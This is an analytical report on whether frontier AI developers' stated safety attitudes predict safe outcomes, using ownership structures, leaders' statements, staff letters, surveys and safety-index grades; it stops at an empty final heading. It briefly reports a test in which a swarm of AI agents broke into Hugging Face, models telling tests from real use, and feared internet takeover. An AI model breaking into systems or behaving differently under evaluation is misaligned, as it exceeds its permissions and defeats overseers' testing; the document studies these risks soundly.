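# Safety Attitudes at Leading AI Developers, and Whether Good Intentions Predict Safe Outcomes

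## The developers, and what it would mean for intentions to predict safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability. There are about a dozen, mostly in the United States and China. Several of their founders said at the outset that the technology could do great harm, and gave that danger as a reason to build it themselves before someone less careful did. People choosing an employer, a supplier or an investment often rely on such statements. They are right to do so only if the developers whose leaders take the risks most seriously also produce the safest systems.

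### The companies and their owners

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent, wholly owns Google DeepMind.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, pledged $1 billion to build AI to benefit humanity rather than shareholders, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. By 2019 it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it set up a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake. That arm is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. The original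 nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns roughly 26% of the company and kept control of it. Microsoft disclosed a 27% stake in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. The Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the body responsible for protecting the mission also benefits financially when the company's value rises.

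Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In a letter to investors, which Boston 25 News quotes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, they said they wanted to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has been listed on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, while a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees". The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) that the trust elects four of the seven directors; Amazon and Google each own stakes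 worth more than $100 billion. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

Meta came to AI from social media. It opened a research laboratory in 2013 to advance the science and publish it openly, and since 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the goal is "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Meta is publicly traded, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Musk started xAI in 2023 to understand the universe, and argued that a sufficiently curious AI would want to keep humanity around. xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. He controls roughly 85% of SpaceX's votes, and shareholders would find it nearly impossible to fire him, as Mint explains in *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

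Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. They made openness central to the company, which publishes the weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines) of many of its models. The founders share ownership with venture investors and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machinery. In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund and named artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do) as its goal. Alibaba, a publicly traded e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models. Moonshot AI and Zhipu, two firms with roots at Tsinghua University, started with venture capital.

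The companies' founding statements barely help to tell them apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, in almost the same words and under the same type of charter. The companies differ far more in who controls them. Musk's attitude matters most at SpaceX, while at Anthropic control is shared by seven people, a trust and, on some questions, the staff. Musk has more control at SpaceX than he once said he wanted at Tesla, his car company, where he wanted enough to keep it on a good course but not so much that nobody could throw him out if he went crazy.

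### From attitude to outcome

A *safety attitude* is what a developer's leaders or staff believe and say about the risks of AI and the priority safety should have. An *intention* is narrower. It is an aim to avoid harm, which a person may state or an observer may infer. Both affect a model only through what people do. Suppose a chief executive believes that the next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. For her belief to make the model safer, she must first act on it, say by deciding to hold the release until biologists have tested the model. The company must then turn her decision into a *safety practice*, which is something it does to reduce risk, by giving the biologists access, time and the power to stop the launch. Finally, the practice must improve the *safety outcome*, which is how the system behaves in tests or in use, including any incidents and harms.

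Investors can prevent a developer's leaders from acting on their intentions. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. This suggests that a board with full legal authority may be unable to enforce any decision opposed by the people who supply the money and computers. It is poor evidence that investors overrule safety decisions, because the board did not present the dispute as one about safety. Mint reports that OpenAI has since warned investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", though a spokesperson called the warning standard legal language.

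KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the share structure that Anthropic's founders built as a way of insulating the company from investors so that it can pursue what it thinks best for humanity. But financial commitments can also constrain a company. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with some $70 billion due within a year, and $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of the infrastructure costs are fixed while revenue varies with use, so slow growth could strain the company's finances, a risk in the filing that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights. No shareholder can outvote the founders, but the company would still have to pay its bills if they held back a model for a year.

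A sincere decision by leaders can also fail in practice if the staff who find a problem have no authority to act on it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, said when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee is of little use unless testers can reach it quickly and it can halt a release.

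Sincere safety efforts can also fail for technical reasons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that a flaw which one model passes on to its successors could be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also said that it could not guarantee its safeguards and that people might circumvent them, as some already have. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions. Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News, so these passages show that a sincere effort can fail but are weak evidence of how often. There is also independent evidence that models have become more likely to distinguish a test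 from real use, so a developer can test conscientiously and still miss a dangerous capability (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

Much of the evidence about practices concerns *safety frameworks*, the policies developers publish to link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. If tests show that a model could, for instance, give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it releases the model or, in some versions, before it trains a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. A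 company can also rewrite its own policy, as some have. Publishing a framework is therefore evidence of what a company intends, and there is evidence of practice when the company follows the framework even though doing so means giving something up.

### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that the more a developer's leaders care about avoiding harm, the safer its systems will be. Amodei holds a strong form of this view. On the day of the listing, he said that the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time", as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. He also promised to take as long as necessary over each system and not to bend to business or political pressure, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The filing justifies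 the founders' votes on the same basis, calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". All these statements come from an interested party, on a day when making them required no sacrifice.

A rival hypothesis is that *competitive position* predicts outcomes better than intentions do. Competitive position is how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this idea mathematically, with developers racing to be first and trading safety for speed. Other sceptics argue that frontier training costs so much that only profit-seeking investors and cloud companies can pay for it, and that these funders will not pay for models a scrupulous developer might decline to release. On this argument, a developer that really put safety first would lose its funding, and the ones that remain behave alike whatever their leaders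 believe.

On Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic concedes that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors. This is compatible with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary only if the time needed turns out to be short.

The remaining hypothesis is that both things matter, and that intentions count only when a developer has room to act on them. That room may come from a lead over competitors, spare cash or owners who cannot object. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, comes close to this view in The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), where she says the real test of Anthropic's commitments will come when the public benefit becomes costly. If the hypothesis is right, companies run by careful and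 careless leaders will differ visibly when both are comfortably ahead, but most of that difference will disappear when both are desperate.

One argument on online AI safety forums is that leaders' intentions are overrated, and that their competence and appetite for power matter more. Competence here includes updating well on evidence and resisting motivated reasoning. Appetite for power means being willing to make dangerous moves alone to get ahead, even in the service of good values. One proponent came to trust Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic, reasoning that Google already has the computers, money and talent it needs, so its incentives have less room to worsen, that a large corporation is more likely to comply with regulators, and that Anthropic had concentrated on automating AI research.

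The premise about automation looks sound, since Zvi also finds it at the core of Anthropic's business plan, but the inference is weaker. Anthropic would answer that a careful developer has to be at the frontier to improve the others, and that answer needs testing on its own merits. The argument also risks circularity, because if the only sign of a company's appetite for power is that it races, that appetite cannot be used to predict the racing. Still, the argument usefully corrects the first hypothesis, since it gives reason to think that surveys of how much leaders worry may measure the wrong trait.

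### What a prediction would look like

In a hypothetical example, an observer ranks five developers by safety attitude (1 is the most concerned) and by competitive position (1 is the furthest ahead), waits two years, and then ranks them by outcome (1 is the safest). The observer ranks attitudes before outcomes because a company that has just had an accident tends to start talking about safety.

| Developer | Attitude | Position | Outcome |
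|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With *n* companies and a gap *d* between each company's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). The squared gaps between attitude and outcome add up to 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Those between position and outcome add up to 2, which gives 0.9. Both predictors look excellent, and position appears to be the better one.

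This is very weak evidence that attitude predicts safety. Five companies can finish in 120 orders, and 8 of those agree with the attitude ranking at least as well as the order in the table does, so chance alone would produce a match this close one time in fifteen. To pass the usual threshold of one in twenty, the attitude ranking would have to match the order exactly or with a single pair of neighbours swapped. If one fewer incident had put A above B, the two correlations would have changed places.

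The third hypothesis asks even more of the data. Write *S* for the safety of outcomes, *I* for intention and *R* for room to act:

*S* = *a* + *bI* + *cR* + *d*(*I* × *R*)

Here *d* is a coefficient, no longer a gap in ranks. If intentions predict outcomes whatever the circumstances, *b* is large. If outcomes depend on a company's position instead, *c* is large while *b* and *d* are close to zero. If intentions matter only when a company has room to act on them, *d* is positive and *b* is small. With four unknowns, five companies leave only one spare observation for estimating the error.

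The five companies are not independent cases. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. If a careful developer does lead the others to improve, its good intentions will improve everyone's outcomes, and a ranking of the companies won't show the effect. If the financial argument is right and only companies willing to race survive at the frontier, the survivors' intentions will differ little, and intention will look like a weak predictor even if it matters a great deal among people in general.

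Differences in capability, money and openness further complicate the comparison. A weak model can look safe because it cannot do much damage, so a developer's safety record may improve because its models have fallen behind. Money pays for testers and delays, so a rich company whose leaders are indifferent to safety may test more than a poor one whose leaders worry about it. A company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, as Anthropic did with the Chinese hacking group, will show more incidents than one that never looks, which counts against the developers with the best attitudes. Publishing a model's weights, as Mistral does, lets outsiders find faults that a closed company could keep secret, but it also lets users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

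Following one company over time removes some of these difficulties, because the founders and their stated beliefs stay roughly the same while the company's competitive position changes quickly. According to Zvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 but had the best model again by the time it filed to go public. If Amodei is right that winning or losing makes no difference, Anthropic's testing and release decisions should look the same in both periods.

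## What leaders and staff say about risk

Most of the evidence for ranking developers by safety attitude comes from leaders' public essays, posts and remarks, and from open letters signed by staff. There are also a few surveys. By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favour of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up, though they meant rather different things by it.

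### The leaders

In May 2023 Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of them had signed a letter two months earlier that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Musk, who founded xAI that year, did sign the letter.

Amodei has since changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026 he was still criticising AI "doomerism", though he also wrote, in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were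 in 2023". By September two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because models were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). And in July, during a test by OpenAI, a swarm of the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

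If this account is sincere, his policy changed much more than his level of concern, because extra time became useful once there were models worth studying. An observer who scored leaders by whether they favoured a slowdown would miss this.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, added an outline for legislation. The outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model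 may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Common Dreams found his proposal more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but quoted critics who want a ban on superintelligent AI and think slowing down is not enough.

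Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His views on what to do about it have changed more. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate committee that a government agency license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 he told reporters he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between those last two statements. Altman described it as the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on that month's staff letter. Jakub Pachocki,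 OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter.

Altman also replied to Amodei's September essay. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

In a 2011 interview, Legg named AI his number one risk for this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He signed the staff letter on pacing in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’ before Altman’s White House*. About two weeks before the letter appeared, Hassabis proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Huxiu. In September he said that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked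 it to Google DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body. In the remarks Yeni Şafak quotes, he left the details open and, unlike Altman, made no promise about evaluators.

Musk, who in 2014 likened building AI to summoning a demon, answered the essay with "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not back any particular policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. This is much weaker than what Amodei asked for. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the attack.

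Zuckerberg has been the most consistent. In 2017 he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios irresponsible. In July 2025 he conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. But on the day the staff letter came out, Huxiu reports, he posted that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and wrote that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Meta's safety attitude is hard to characterise when its chief executive and chief scientist disagree in public on the same day.

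Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, said in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about creating God and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. In 2025 he stressed the danger that people who rely on AI would lose their skills.

On this evidence, Meta and Mistral differ from the other four developers. Ranking those four is harder. Amodei has made the most detailed proposals and Musk the vaguest, but a leader may write detailed proposals because he cares about safety or because he enjoys writing.

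### Letters signed by staff

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, one of whom had earlier been at Anthropic (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to support "a culture of open criticism" (The Hill). They also wanted protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). If contracts prevented other staff from speaking, their silence in 2024 is weak evidence that they were content.

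In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a much more radical statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Few people at frontier developers signed. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only company leader who signed was Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

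The largest letter by far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. More than 1,200 people had signed it within about a day, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wrote that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

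akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and counts them by employer. The researcher Andrew Trask then divided slightly later counts by each employer's number of employees on LinkedIn, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes his calculation.

| Employer | "Right to warn", 2024 (current and former staff) | Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Share of staff who signed in 2026 |
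|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (a former employee, also counted under Google DeepMind) | 6 | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 11 | 4 | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 2 | 5 | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 62 | not calculated |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the letter in 2026. Both companies endorsed it, so official permission does not explain the gap. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, and it is easier for staff to sign when their bosses have. The Anthropic signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, which might mean that people throughout the company are concerned or that signing had become the norm. Google's figure is rougher still, because the signatories come from across Google, including its cloud business, while Zvi takes the headcount of 10,219 to be DeepMind's alone.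 If he is right, the true share at DeepMind is lower. He also found xAI's absence conspicuous.

Signing was much safer for staff in 2026 than in 2024, because they were largely agreeing with their employers instead of complaining about them. Axios reports that OpenAI helped to shape the 2026 wording. Even so, nearly a quarter of the 2026 signatories withheld their names.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new tools would not become excessive. By contrast, Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow it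 down to survive. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, complained that the text played down the problem. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and the right choice, since a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. The Superintelligence Statement supports his view, since fifteen people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, while more than a thousand at the same companies signed the milder letter nine months later. The break-in at Hugging Face must also have persuaded some people to sign the later letter.

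Staff sometimes oppose their employers. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. Their companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement with the Department of War that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatures are stronger evidence of what the staff believed because signing went against what management seemed to want. The letter also suggests that employees' views are an unreliable guide to their company's intentions.

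### Surveys

A letter attracts people who already agree with it, but a survey can in principle reach everyone else. The largest recent survey gives a very different picture. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. After asking about the balance of risks and benefits and about particular harms, they ended with an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%).

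The researchers were also more optimistic about AI than the public. Of those surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 British survey of the general public. Both groups ranked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the most likely harms.

More researchers may take catastrophe seriously than the 3% who named it in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which asked for a single greatest worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, which were coded separately. Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 5% may well worry more about fake news, which is already here. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked for probabilities instead, and the median answer for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat respondents as forecasters and hide their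 uncertainty. That is a fair complaint, but their own question records only the worry that comes first to mind, not how likely or how bad respondents think the other risks are.

The survey has other limits. It came out in March 2026, but respondents answered it in June and July 2024, well before the events that changed Amodei's mind. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; 5.3% of those invited finished it. 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results describe the field in general much better than they describe frontier developers.

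An older survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), did reach people at those developers. In April and May 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts from leading labs, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Each rated up to 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The average rating was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Almost everyone (98%) agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. The statement that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, the item closest to pacing, drew the most disagreement (16.2%).

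The survey by Schuett and colleagues is not good evidence that people inside the labs care more about safety than their critics do. Respondents were chosen for their expertise in safety and governance, so those from the labs were probably among the most safety-minded people there. The statistical test that found a difference between the groups treated more than two thousand ratings from 51 people as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement.

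Both surveys group respondents by sector, not by employer, so they cannot show whether Anthropic's staff worry more about risk than OpenAI's or Meta's. The signatures are the only evidence for that comparison, and they are flawed.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A chief executive risks very little by saying that AI is dangerous, and can gain a lot. Amodei describes the benefit for hiring in Part 2, where he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Quartz read his January essay as partly a positioning statement. Anthropic had already submitted a draft filing to go public when he published the September essay. Another possible motive is to encourage regulation, since rules that apply to every company can protect those already ahead.

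Whether a company is ahead or behind does not explain very well why it wants to slow the industry, because either position can be cited as a motive. A leading company may be trying to preserve its lead, but Huxiu mentions sceptics who said in July that former leaders had fallen behind and now wanted to change the rules. A stronger objection is that a company can advocate coordinated pacing at little risk to itself. Amodei promises that such pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, and a company that slows only when its rivals do gives up little relative to them.

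What would be more convincing is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals intentions because a developer without them would not pay its price. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants and their degrees. Suppose a delay costs a developer *c* in lost revenue and lead, and earns it *B* in reputation with recruits, regulators and investors. A careful developer also values the added safety at *v*, while a careless one puts no value on it. The careful developer will delay if *B* + *v* is greater than *c*, and the careless one only if *B* alone is. So the delay tells them apart only when

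*B* < *c* < *B* + *v*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reputational reward *B* is 3, *c* is 5 and *v* is 4. The careful developer would gain 2 by delaying and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one delays. If *B* rises to 6, both delay. Both kinds of developer make speeches because a speech has a *c* close to zero.

Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that responsible companies can draw the others along by winning staff and customers. The better this works, the more often careless companies would act responsibly too. That may be good for the world, but it raises *B*, so a responsible act reveals less about any company's motives.

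The reply to the charge of cheap talk is that some of these statements came with a commercial sacrifice. In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his argument that this is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, that the company kept shipping products, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. On that view, *B* exceeded *c*, and a careless company would have done the same.

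The share price is poor evidence for this because index funds had to buy the stock that day, as the blog's author concedes. More importantly, he also concedes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it is reasonable to believe that the company moved the date. How much it gave up by doing so is still unknown, and one delay is a small sample, since Zvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices and sometimes declines to. Comparisons of safety practices also find that what developers say publicly can differ from what they do.

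Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, signed the pacing letter in July and resigned in September, saying that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. A resignation is better evidence of what someone believes than a signature, because it means giving up a job. It also changes who is left at the company. People join a developer partly for its reputation and leave when they lose faith in it, so the staff of a company seen as careful will sound careful for as long as it is seen that way, and those who stay after a disappointment will be the ones it bothered least.

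## Safety practices compared across developers

Statements about risk are easy to make, so a better guide may be how developers test their models, who oversees the results and what they publish. The most thorough comparison of these practices is the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies from A to F. The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the Superintelligence Statement of 2025, has published four editions of the index since 2024. In the latest, from July 2026, no company scored higher than a C+.

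### How the Index works

For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs, or lets outsiders run, for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms covers benchmark results, incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks covers published policies, and Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowers, and Information Sharing covers disclosure, public messaging and positions on regulation.

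The staff collected evidence for each indicator on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents and press reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for earlier editions.

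Seven reviewers then read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. A company's score for a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The company receives the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3) rather than a B− (2.7).

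The institute relies on public information because companies control what outsiders can see, and it picked indicators on which companies could be distinguished using the available evidence. It left out spending on protecting model weights from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers may give more weight to the indicators they consider most critical within a domain. They grade against fixed descriptions of each letter grade, so that a company's size or country does not change what they expect of it. The indicators stay largely the same between editions, which allows comparisons over time.

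### The grades and how they have moved

The scores from the winter 2025 edition come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2026 score | Grade | Winter 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.98 |
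| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The Future of Life Institute's first AI company safety assessment, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since caught up somewhat with Anthropic, but nearly all of their improvement came before the end of 2025.

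Small changes since then mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after losing only 0.03 points. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives a company a B instead of a C, its domain score rises by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is too much to explain this way. xAI may have fallen partly because it didn't answer the survey, since its grade for Information Sharing went from a C to a D. Meta rose after it published a fuller framework and did more testing.

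| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current Harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential Safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

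Governance contributes most to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, followed by Current Harms, disclosure and the safety framework. Anthropic has no lead in Risk Assessment, where its grade fell from a B in the winter to a C+. One possible reason is that none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model the reviewers graded. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run these trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7.

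The Future of Life Institute's website still listed the summer edition as the current one on 2 December 2026, so a winter 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared. The grades therefore do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to admit outside evaluators, or an accord of 29 September in which six companies, including xAI, agreed to have outsiders assess their safety practices and report to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* doubts that these voluntary commitments go much further than existing ones. They would be a large change for xAI if the company keeps to them.

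### Where practices differ, and where they do not

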